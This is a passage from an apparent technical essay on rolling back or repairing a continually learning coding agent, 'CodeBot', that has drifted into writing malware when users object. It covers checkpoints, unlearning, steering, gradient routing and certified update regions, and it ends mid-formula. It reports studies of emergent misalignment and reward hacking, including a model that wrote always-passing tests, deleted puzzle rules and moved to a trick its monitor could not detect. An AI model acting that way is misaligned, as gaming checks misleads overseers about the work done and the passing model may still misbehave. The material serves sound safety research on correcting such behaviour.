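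The launch version is worth keeping permanently because it has usually been tested the most and gives later versions a fixed standard for comparison. If each release may score up to 0.05 points worse than the previous one on a 100-point refusal test, a year of releases could lose 88 points in total even though every release passes. Lonkar proposes comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and counting the accumulated loss whenever the operator replaces that reference.

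### Storing fewer or smaller checkpoints

Saving every checkpoint makes the search precise, but a year of full checkpoints at 912 GB each would take about 1.6 petabytes. Old copies can also retain information about users that the operator has promised to delete. The operator could keep fewer copies by spacing them more widely as they age, such as copies roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 updates old, plus the launch version, for a total of 12. If the harm began 100 updates ago, the copy from 128 updates ago is clean, and restoring it loses only about six extra days of learning. At worst, the operator has to go back about twice as far as necessary, or to launch if the harm began more than about 1,024 updates ago.

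This schedule suits problems that the operator notices quickly. For a slow drift that goes unnoticed for months, evenly spaced copies may be better. An operator who can only replace old copies with new ones can't keep the spacing perfectly even, but *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) shows how to keep it close. With fewer than 60 copies, the distance from any moment back to the nearest earlier copy can stay below 1.55 times the ideal gap. Thirty-two copies spread over a year have an ideal gap of 11 days, so the operator could always find a copy from no more than about 17 days before the moment they want to return to.

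Another option is to store only what changed. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky reduced a 14 GB copy of the served weights to a 140 MB patch without losing information. At the same ratio, a year of patches for CodeBot would take about 2.5 TB. But that patch covers one training step, and a five-hour update may contain many. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports compressing the differences between saved checkpoints of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to as little as 38% of their original size. At that ratio, a year of updates for CodeBot would take about 93 TB.

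| What the operator keeps for a year | Approximate storage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every full checkpoint | 1,600 TB | Cost |
| Served weights after every update | 245 TB | No optimizer state |
| Served weights once a week, plus lossless patches | 10 to 100 TB | No optimizer state; a damaged patch spoils the versions that depend on it |
| 32 full checkpoints, almost evenly spaced | 29 TB | Gaps of up to about 17 days |
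| 12 full checkpoints, spaced more widely with age | 11 TB | Gaps of months between the oldest copies |

Other methods save space by discarding some precision. Eisenman and colleagues cut storage for Facebook's recommendation models by a factor of 2.5 to 8, Hao and colleagues cut it by a factor of up to 7 for groups of related models, and *DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) compressed fine-tuning changes up to tenfold. These systems are designed to preserve accuracy or general quality, so a restored model may not refuse the same requests as the original. The operator should repeat the safety tests on the restored model.

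Adapters can be smaller still. *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs* suggests storing each day's learning as a separate adapter. If each adapter is the same fraction of the model's size as in the earlier rank-16 example, a year of daily adapters would take up about 400 GB. The operator could return to any day by leaving off the later adapters, although the low rank would limit what the agent could learn each day.

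A patch works only with the exact versions it was computed from. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) encodes most changes as a mask that marks which bits differ. If a stored value changes from 0101 to 0110, the mask is 0011. Applying the mask to the old value gives the new one, and applying it again restores the old one, so an operator with the current weights and a complete series of masks could reconstruct the agent's earlier versions one at a time. But an error in one mask would carry over into every version reconstructed with it. Weekly full copies limit how many versions such an error can affect.

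### Showing that a checkpoint is unaltered

A hash can show whether the checkpoint being restored is the one that was saved. The SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. The operator records the hash when saving a checkpoint and calculates it again before restoring. The hash should cover the memories, configuration and optimizer state as well as the weights, so that the check also catches the right weights paired with the wrong memories.

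Abdullah X warns that hashes don't protect against someone who can replace both the checkpoint and its recorded hash. Signed records, or copies of the hashes held by an outside party, make such a replacement harder. A year of hashes takes up only 56 kilobytes and reveals none of the weights, so an outsider could keep them all. A hash can show that a checkpoint is missing but can't restore it, so it also helps to use storage that blocks edits and deletions for a fixed period. A coding agent that can run commands should have no access to its own backups.

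A matching hash shows only that the checkpoint hasn't changed since it was saved. The hash will still match if CodeBot already had the harmful preference by then.

### What the agent loses

If the harm began in month two and the operator found it in month six, returning to the month-two checkpoint erases four months of learning. Jackson and colleagues' results for a commercial coding assistant give some idea of what would be lost. In a comparison conducted with real users, their updates made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and reduced delays by 10.3%. An operator would probably accept a loss of that size to stop an agent from writing malware, but might not accept it to fix a minor quirk such as mentioning goblins.

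The runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment give a more direct measure of how much skill a rollback loses. Returning to the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill in five of seven cases, and 75% in the worst. CodeBot would probably lose more, because it keeps encountering new material, while these models were learning a single task.

Restoring an agent's old version may not fully restore its performance. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when embodied agents met sensor noise, delayed movements and other disturbances after an upgrade. Even after a rollback, the agents' success at tasks only partly recovered.

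With a suitable log, an operator could recover much of the useful learning. Abdullah X recorded the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, then restarted from a checkpoint saved before the first unwanted example and repeated the training without the unwanted ones. When a random 5% of examples were removed from the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the weights and optimizer state matched those of a separate run that gave the same examples zero weight, bit for bit.

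Replay saves little time when the harmful examples are scattered. If m of them fall at random points in the training, the first comes on average about 1/(m+1) of the way through, and the operator has to repeat everything after it, or about m/(m+1) of the training. That is half the training on average for one harmful example and 95% for 20. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

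The log of training settings and example identifiers was only 0.02% to 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint, but replay also needs the examples themselves, which CodeBot's operator discarded. The operator can recover some of the lost learning by training CodeBot again on the public documentation for a new library, but users' corrections are gone unless the users kept their own copies.

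## Reversing a change without a clean checkpoint

If every surviving copy of CodeBot already has the harmful preference, the operator has nothing safe to restore and must repair the current weights. The operator could try to recover the earlier weights, reproduce the earlier behaviour, or produce the agent that would exist if the harmful events had never happened.

The agent with one weight shows how much these can differ. Its weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each reward. A harmful first reward of 2 takes it to 1, and a useful second reward of 1.4 takes it to 1.2. Suppose the agent writes malware whenever its weight is above 0.8.

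| Version of the agent | Weight | After one more reward of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2 | 1.025, writes malware |
| Earlier weights | 0 | 0.425, refuses |
| Harmful event never happened | 0.7 | 0.775, refuses |
| Earlier behaviour, by almost the smallest change | 0.79 | 0.82, writes malware |

All three repaired agents now refuse, so a test of refusals can't distinguish them. But restoring the earlier weights also erases the useful lesson the agent had learned, and the smallest repair fails after a single reward.

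### Recovering lost weights from several adapters

The earlier weights sometimes survive in disguise. Suppose the operator made a version of CodeBot for each of several customers by adding a LoRA adapter to the launch weights, then kept only the combined results. For each weight matrix, version i is

Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

where W is the lost original and BᵢAᵢ has a low rank. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), by Horwitz and colleagues, presents a method called Spectral DeTuning that looks for a W consistent with all the versions. It starts from a guess, subtracts the guess from each version, and keeps only the strongest pieces of each difference, which serve as estimates of the adapters. Removing those estimates from the versions and averaging what remains gives a better guess, and the method repeats the process.

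One adapted version isn't enough to identify the original weights, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from it gives a possible original. Two versions may not be enough either. Suppose one has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the other has (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the adapters have rank 1, the original could be all zeros, but it could also have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), since each version differs from that matrix in a single entry. A third version with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) rules out the second candidate, because subtracting one from the other leaves a matrix of rank 2. For one Mistral language model, Horwitz and colleagues recovered weights that behaved like the originals only when they used eight adapted models.

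Monthly copies of a single CodeBot are much less suitable. Each month's learning builds on the last, so the total change may no longer have a low rank, and full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank. The method could also leave in place any change shared by every version. If all the customers' adapters had learned to accept the same excuse in the same way, the recovered CodeBot might accept it too.

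### Subtracting the unwanted change

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a way to remove a behaviour by subtraction:

θ′ = θ − λτ

The task vector τ is the weight change that results from fine-tuning a model on the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets how much of it to subtract. The paper reports that this can remove toxic language, or even a whole skill, while keeping performance elsewhere. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines θ as the model before any fine-tuning. CodeBot's operator may not have those weights, but could train a copy of the current CodeBot to give in to objections even more readily, take the resulting weight change as τ, and subtract λτ from the real CodeBot's weights. The operator would need to know what the harmful change does, but not what caused it.

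Later updates alter the effect of a harmful event, so the right λ depends on those updates. In the table's example, the harmful reward raised the weight by 1, and the weight is now 1.2. Without that reward it would have been 0.7, so the right correction is to subtract only half of the original increase, which an operator without a log wouldn't know.

A task vector also tends to contain more than the unwanted behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning on toxic text moves two weights by (2, 1), but fine-tuning on almost any text moves the first weight by 2. Subtracting only (0, 1) removes the part specific to toxic text without disturbing the general part. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) applies this idea to Llama-2-7B and estimates the shared part from seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting the whole vector could not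 reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge, but subtracting only the part specific to toxicity reduced it and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

Even a precise edit can damage a good habit if it depends on the same weights as a bad one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed weights important for sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and largely kept their reading comprehension, factual recall and coding ability. But they also became less responsive to credible sources. A CodeBot repaired this way might ignore correct bug reports as well as false excuses.

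### When a correction works at another checkpoint

An operator who works out a correction in month six would like to keep using it as CodeBot keeps learning. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested something similar with small models that predict chess moves. During training, they withheld the learning signal for replies to check, so the models read those moves but never learned from predicting them. At several checkpoints, they then supplied the signal until the model put 60% of its probability on legal replies. They also ran a control from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps without the signal. They subtracted the control's weight change to isolate the part due to the new lesson, then added that part to other checkpoints without further training.

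In a model with 9.7 million parameters, a change made after 193 million training tokens raised the legal share from between 33% and 37% to 59% at its own checkpoint and 61% to 62% at every later one. At two earlier checkpoints, the share reached only 54% and 45%. Results were similar in a larger model, where a change of just 1.5% of the weights' overall size still worked after the model had trained on more than eight times as many tokens. In the smaller models, Marosi and Antal also tried the changes on a run that had started from different random weights, but the changes had no benefit there.

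The type of lesson mattered too. When Marosi and Antal taught the larger model an arbitrary rule that gave each correct move a different label, the change gave 62% at its own checkpoint, 37% at the next and 7% at the last. A correction may last longer if it fits what the agent is already learning, and a quirk may need a fresh correction for each release. But all these tests added a skill, and subtracting a preference might work differently.

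Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, found that adding the changes from fine-tuning one checkpoint to another can do harm when the two are too far apart. They took five checkpoints from the initial training of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and added each set of changes to the other checkpoints. Before any change, the last checkpoint solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the changes from its nearest neighbour raised this to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly, while adding those from the earliest checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%.

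Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. CodeBot's operator could check this with little compute by averaging two checkpoints and testing the result. The chess changes came from much shorter training, which may be why they transferred better.

Transfer between separately trained models is harder because each may use different internal units for the same job. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) calculate a few gradients in the new model and use their signs to filter the old change. If the change is (3, −2, 1) and the new model's gradients indicate that all three weights should increase, the filter sets the −2 to zero and keeps (3, 0, 1). *Transporting Task Vectors across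 Different Architectures without Training* (2026) instead looks for a change that has the same effect on the new model's activations, which also works between models of different sizes. These methods might help an operator carry a safety correction to a new base model, but neither turns the new model into the old CodeBot.

### Steering away from a direction

If the operator has found a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to the harmful preference, the simplest correction is to subtract a multiple of it whenever the model runs. A layer that normally calculates Wh + b then calculates

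Wh + b − mv

where m is the strength of the correction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing the constant b, so the operator can make the correction permanent by editing the weights.

Results from steering vary. Vetter and colleagues brought misalignment in their models close to its original level by steering individual features. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports only a partial recovery for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to give risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The model gave none before that training. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, compared with 56.3% originally, so steering did not restore the original model on either measure.

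Steering can also push individual answers the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that the standard method does this on many inputs. They also identified directions in which a small change to the steering vector has an unusually large effect on behaviour, and steering along them had the opposite of the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases. An operator who checked only the average refusal rate could miss conversations that steering had made worse.

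A constant correction applies whether or not the conversation needs it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) measured how far a user's opinion pulled a model's answers. Stronger subtraction reduced the pull but also reduced general ability. Telling the models to answer objectively increased the pull by 8% to 29%, so CodeBot's operator shouldn't assume that an instruction to ignore excuses would help.

### Retraining on good examples

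The operator could also train CodeBot on examples of the right behaviour, and some results suggest that this takes very little data. Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI team that found the toxic persona feature, started with a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Those steps add up to 140 examples, although the total is listed as 120 in the paper's text and 200 in its summary table.

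Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps. But after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject may reverse the harmful training, while examples from another subject mainly stop its effects from spreading. For CodeBot, general examples of good behaviour may therefore be a poor substitute for conversations in which it politely keeps refusing after an objection.

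*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt the speed of such recoveries. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to realign after 40 safe examples and to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

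Emergent misalignment mainly shows up as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a standard test that uses harmful requests showed little sign of it. CodeBot has the opposite problem of complying with harmful requests, so the small amounts of data in these studies may not be enough to repair it.

A retrained model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the usual questions, its misalignment was close to zero. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the earlier coding task, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Even at that low rate, an agent with a million users would produce many misaligned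 answers.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) suggests which situations to test. It found that misalignment carries over easily to new topics but less easily to new tasks. A model trained to be a bad tutor, for example, was worst when tutoring, whatever the subject. CodeBot's operator should therefore vary the form of the conversation more than the program requested, and include many cases in which CodeBot refuses and the user objects.

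### Testing whether the preference comes back

In a relapse test, researchers train a repaired model on the harmful behaviour again and measure how quickly it returns. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran this test on models from three families in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on bad advice, retrained them on good advice until their misalignment rate was back to normal, and then trained them on bad advice again. Models with more of the original bad training relapsed faster, even though all of them started the last stage with about the same misalignment rate. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive or negative film reviews.

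A trace of the earlier training was also detectable before any relapse. After the longest training on bad advice, and once its behaviour had fully recovered, a small Gemma model still gave each token of the bad advice a probability about 20% higher, on average, than it had at the start.

This is possible because a refusal rate measures only the total probability of refusing. Suppose CodeBot has two ways to refuse, each with a probability of 45%, and two ways to comply, by writing a complete program or a rough sketch, each with a probability of 5%. After the drift and the repair, it again refuses 90% of the time, but the complete program now has a probability of 9% and the sketch 1%. If a user then rewards the complete program, and the training step acts directly on the scores of the four replies, the rate of compliance initially rises about 1.4 times as fast as it would have at launch, because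 training raises a reply's probability faster when the reply is already fairly likely.

A repair can last longer if its training examples are varied. When Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse with the same sentence every time, later training eroded the refusals faster than when the training data contained refusals in ten styles, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. CodeBot's operator should therefore write varied refusals. These experiments used supervised examples and small learning rates, so they don't show how quickly CodeBot would lose its refusals when learning from rewards.

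The chess models regained a lost skill especially easily. Marosi and Antal compared models that had never learned from replies to check with models that had learned the skill and lost it, through deliberate removal or because the signal stopped. Starting from the same score, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target as those that had lost it. The difference was smaller, and sometimes absent, for a grammatical skill in models trained on web text.

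Gradient ascent runs training backwards to make a model worse at chosen examples. After it was used to remove a model's skill at replying to check, ordinary chess training restored most of the skill within 12 steps, even though that training still excluded replies to check. An agent that keeps learning after a repair could recover its old preference in the same way, even if no user rewards it.

### What approximate unlearning achieves

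Gradient ascent is a common form of approximate unlearning, which avoids retraining the whole model. Its usual target is the model that would exist if it had never learned from those data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance from that target by comparing the two models' predictions on m test inputs:

d = (1/m) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; θ_unlearned) − f(xᵢ; θ_retrained)‖²

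For linear models trained in stages, gradient ascent that uses only the data to be forgotten provably can't bring d close to zero reliably, because the result depends on the order of the stages. Suppose two models learned from the same data in different orders and now have errors of 0.01 and 0.02 on an example to be forgotten. If each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error by 1.1, the gap between the models grows from 0.01 to about 1.17 after 50 steps, so they can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

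Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on order in five Llama and Qwen language models. Gradient ascent worked most slowly on whatever each model had learned last, so a recent harmful lesson might be especially hard to remove. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that also use the data to be kept, or systems that prepare for removal during training. CodeBot's operator would have to simulate both the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept.

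Relapse tests suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods cut accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 40%, where guessing would give about 35%. After one training pass on similar questions, accuracy with most methods was back above 45%, and after five it was around 50%. With the paper's own method, which projects the unwanted information out of the model's activations, accuracy stayed below 40%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that even harmless retraining brought back the forgotten knowledge in most models.

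*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found similar results in Llama models that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking. Modest retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject, and by 30 after a newer variant. Resistance to relapse can also be misleading, since unlearning may have damaged the model too badly for it to learn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports an addition to existing methods that reduces relapse even when the models compared start with the same accuracy on the forgotten subject, so better unlearning seems possible.

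If an unlearned model quickly regains old knowledge, that doesn't prove the knowledge survived, since a model that never had it might learn it just as fast. *UNO* (2025) therefore also ran its relapse tests on image generators retrained without the forgotten material. After brief training on 20 examples, every unlearned model of handwritten digits produced less of that material than the retrained one, while every unlearned model of celebrity faces produced more. The models' behaviour immediately after unlearning would not have predicted this difference.

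CodeBot's operator may have no unexposed copy to compare it with. A made-up preference would be a poor substitute, because even chess models that had never learned from replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the arbitrary rule as for the real one. The best comparison would probably be the public model that CodeBot started from, if there was one. The operator could train that model on ordinary coding sessions, then expose it and the repaired CodeBot to the same simulated objections and count how many it takes before each starts writing malware.

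## Update methods that keep changes separable and bounded

CodeBot's operator would need fewer repairs if they had planned for them when choosing the update method. An operator who expects to discard events can store different lessons in different weights, limit how the weights can change, or score each event before discarding it.

### Separate adapters for separate lessons

The simplest design is to train a separate LoRA adapter each month. If CodeBot learned to accept excuses in March, the operator can remove the March adapter and keep the others. But this works badly when each adapter was trained on top of the earlier ones.

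In the previous section's one-weight agent, a harmful reward of 2 raised the weight from 0 to 1, and a useful reward of 1.4 then raised it to 1.2. If each change is stored as a separate adapter, the adapters hold +1 and +0.2. Removing the first leaves a weight of 0.2, but an agent that had never received the harmful reward would have a weight of 0.7. Most of the useful lesson is lost too, because the second adapter contains only the extra movement needed after the first.

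The operator could instead train each adapter separately, starting from the launch weights each time. The adapters would then contribute +1 and +0.7, and dropping the first would leave exactly 0.7. But with both adapters in place, the agent would run at 1.7, well above the 1.2 it reaches by learning the lessons in turn.

Real adapters can also interfere when added together. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp on top of a frozen 800-million-parameter model. Each adapter used alone worked about as well as including its subject in the model's original training, but with all four switched on, performance fell in every subject.

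An operator can avoid adding adapters together by giving each user group its own and using only one at a time. If CodeBot wrote malware only when using one group's adapter, the operator would also know which group's sessions to suspect. Learning is slower, though, as in the earlier experiment with simulated users, because no group benefits from another's sessions.

### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) took this isolation further with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The operator divides the data into shards and trains a separate copy of the model on each. Each copy learns its shard in slices, and the operator saves its weights before each new slice. The system combines the copies' answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a record, the operator takes the copy trained on it, restores the weights saved before the slice that contained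 the record, and retrains from there without it.

*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) estimates that a removal takes, on average, half the computation needed to train one copy. With 20 copies, that is 2.5% of the computation for full training, but each answer takes 20 times as much computation to produce. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that complex tasks need other techniques, such as starting from an already trained model, to limit the loss of accuracy.

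The savings also shrink when removals affect many shards, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. For example, 60 harmful sessions spread at random across 20 shards would affect about 19 of them. Sorting the data can help. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses structured subsets to confine retraining to particular components when the operator removes a whole class of images.

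*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) explains that SISA retrains on the examples that remain, so CodeBot's operator couldn't carry out that step without a record of them. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes later versions that replace full copies of the model with small adapters, which makes retraining take less computation but still requires the data.

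Without the data, the operator can still drop a whole copy. Testing the copies one at a time would show which ones had learned to write malware, even if the majority vote had hidden it. Dropping a copy removes everything it learned, good and bad. The isolation would also be imperfect for an agent in use, because users respond to the combined answer, so one copy's bad habit could affect the feedback that all the others learn from.

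### Routing lessons into chosen weights

Gradient routing separates lessons inside a single network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced masks that control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In a later version, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the mask directly to the weights' gradients. With a simple training rule, the k-th group of weights changes by

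Δθₖ = −η mₖ(x) ∇ₖℓ(x)

where η is the step size and ∇ₖℓ(x) is the gradient for that group on example x. The mask mₖ(x) is 1 if the group may learn from x and 0 if it may not.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small group of weights for an unwanted subject. Examples labelled as belonging to that subject update only the reserved weights. For some of the other examples, the network runs with the reserved weights switched off, so that the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all the weights. After training, the operator sets the reserved weights to zero.

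An operator will never label every harmful example, so it matters which weights the unlabelled ones change. Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved weights absorb much of the effect of these examples. Suppose a prediction is the sum of a reserved weight and an ordinary weight, and it should equal 1. If labelled examples have already raised the reserved weight to 0.8, training on an unlabelled example can add only the remaining 0.2, which is split between the two weights.

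Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the other weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish so that the Spanish could later be removed, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

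They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained without biology or related subjects. When RMU, the unlearning method discussed earlier, was used instead, it took 13 million. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%.

Roland and colleagues tested a version called GRAM, which gives each subject its own removable module, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. In one test, they left half the data unlabelled and measured how well a model predicted text on subjects it was supposed to lack. GRAM matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while models that relied on filtering or separate adapters matched one 85% of the way through. GRAM's figure is still high partly because general text teaches much of what a model needs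 to predict specialist text. Switching on several GRAM modules together did no harm, unlike adding adapters. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and hasn't used the method in a production model.

### Containing a bad habit learned from rewards

Removing a preference is different from removing a subject such as biology, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to CodeBot's situation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles that required it to return a solution and the code that tested it. The reward depended only on passing that test, so the model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first trick.

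When the team penalised the detected cheating, the model stopped using that method and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. An operator who trusted the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

The GRAFT method leaves the reward unchanged and trains two adapters, one of which is disposable and can be removed after training. Attempts with detected cheating update only the disposable adapter, while all other attempts update both. The model also practises separate coding problems with the disposable adapter switched off. With both adapters on, it used the detected trick in up to 38% of attempts. Removing the disposable adapter reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before this training. When the team trained both adapters on everything and then removed one, the model still cheated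 about 22% of the time.

In another test, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on transcripts of coding tasks. Half the transcripts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When told to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. GRAFT also did better than a version that first trained the disposable adapter on labelled cheating, froze it, and then trained the useful adapter on the remaining data. But the team ran each method only once, and the differences were much less clear without the instruction to cheat.

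The method can fail if the model cheats so often that it produces no honest attempts to learn from, if useful skills end up in the disposable adapter, or if undetected cheating has too little in common with the detected kind. In the puzzle experiment, the model made its attempts with both adapters on, so an operator who did the same with CodeBot would be giving real users the version that misbehaves.

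The operator must also decide where to store each lesson before discarding the event. For CodeBot, a simple rule could be to train only the disposable adapter on sessions in which a user objects to a refusal. This would keep the drift in refusals inside the adapter, but a habit nobody anticipated could still spread through the ordinary weights.

Moving something the network has already learned is harder. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added eight removable experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on ordinary text, and taught the model to send each kind of text to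 the experts trained on it.

In a model called Intern-S2, removing the new experts cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Almost three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing therefore remained elsewhere in the network. Applying RMU to the remaining network lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

Jin and colleagues then put the removable experts back, trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and removed the experts again. Accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 82.0% for a model treated only with RMU, but much of the hazardous knowledge had still returned. For an agent that keeps learning, the comparison suggests leaving the removable part in place during updates, so that it can absorb related lessons, and removing it before release.

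### Keeping updates inside a certified region

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that introduced CodeBot proposes drift bounds, which would keep a deployed agent within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed them. A limit on the size of the weight change would be easy to enforce, but in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, the size of the change predicted harmful behaviour poorly.

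In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead compute a region T of weights in which a chosen property provably holds. For every θ in T, the average of φ(θ; x) over the relevant inputs x must be at most δ. For CodeBot, φ could be 1 when it complies with a malware request and 0 when it refuses, so δ = 0.05 would allow it to comply with up to 5% of those requests.

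The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose CodeBot refuses a request when w₁ + 2w₂ is at least 3, and its weights are 2 and 1, for a score of 4. If w₁ stays between 1.6 and 2.4 and w₂ between 0.7 and 1.3, the lowest possible score is 1.6 + 1.4 = 3, so CodeBot still refuses the request at every point in the box. In a deep network, the method calculates the worst case layer by layer and enlarges the box as far as the requirement allows.

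It then projects each proposed update into the box by moving any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. An update to (1.2, 1.5) would become (1.6, 1.3). The guarantee holds whatever data produced the update, even an attacker's, so the operator doesn't need to keep the data. But the box excludes some harmless changes because it limits each weight separately. The original update in this example would have been safe, with a score of 4.2.

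Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs that a network learned in stages, and on hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis in several languages. The method was generally competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting, and it guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. In the language tests, however, only one layer on top of a frozen language model could change.

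The restriction can make learning much harder. In one digit test, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39%. Giving the method sample data from the second task in advance, so that it could allow change where that task needed it, raised accuracy to 73%. Results varied widely between runs. CodeBot's operator couldn't provide such data for libraries that don't exist yet. The worst-case calculation also becomes looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change.

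A certificate based on test data also covers much less than a preference does. With 1,000 randomly chosen test requests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety margin of about 3.9 percentage points for a guarantee with 95% confidence. That guarantee covers only average behavior on requests of the same kind. If users object to a refusal in 2% of the test cases, CodeBot could give in every time and still meet an average requirement of 95%. It could also learn to praise bad code, which a test of refusals doesn't measure. A certified preference would have to cover situations missing from the test, including long conversations.

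### Scoring events before discarding them

The operator could also calculate each event's effect during the update, save the result and then delete the event. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method whose fastest form does this calculation with almost no extra running time.

The Shapley value comes from game theory and averages how much an example adds to every possible combination of the others. Suppose either of two sessions would be enough to teach CodeBot a bad habit. Removing just one changes nothing, so a method that removes one session at a time gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Calculating it directly would mean retraining the model on many subsets of the data. The in-run method instead divides the effect of each training step among the examples used in it. With plain gradient steps, and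 in its simplest form, the score of event z for test case v is

c(z) = η ∇ℓ(v; θ(t)) · ∇ℓ(z; θ(t))

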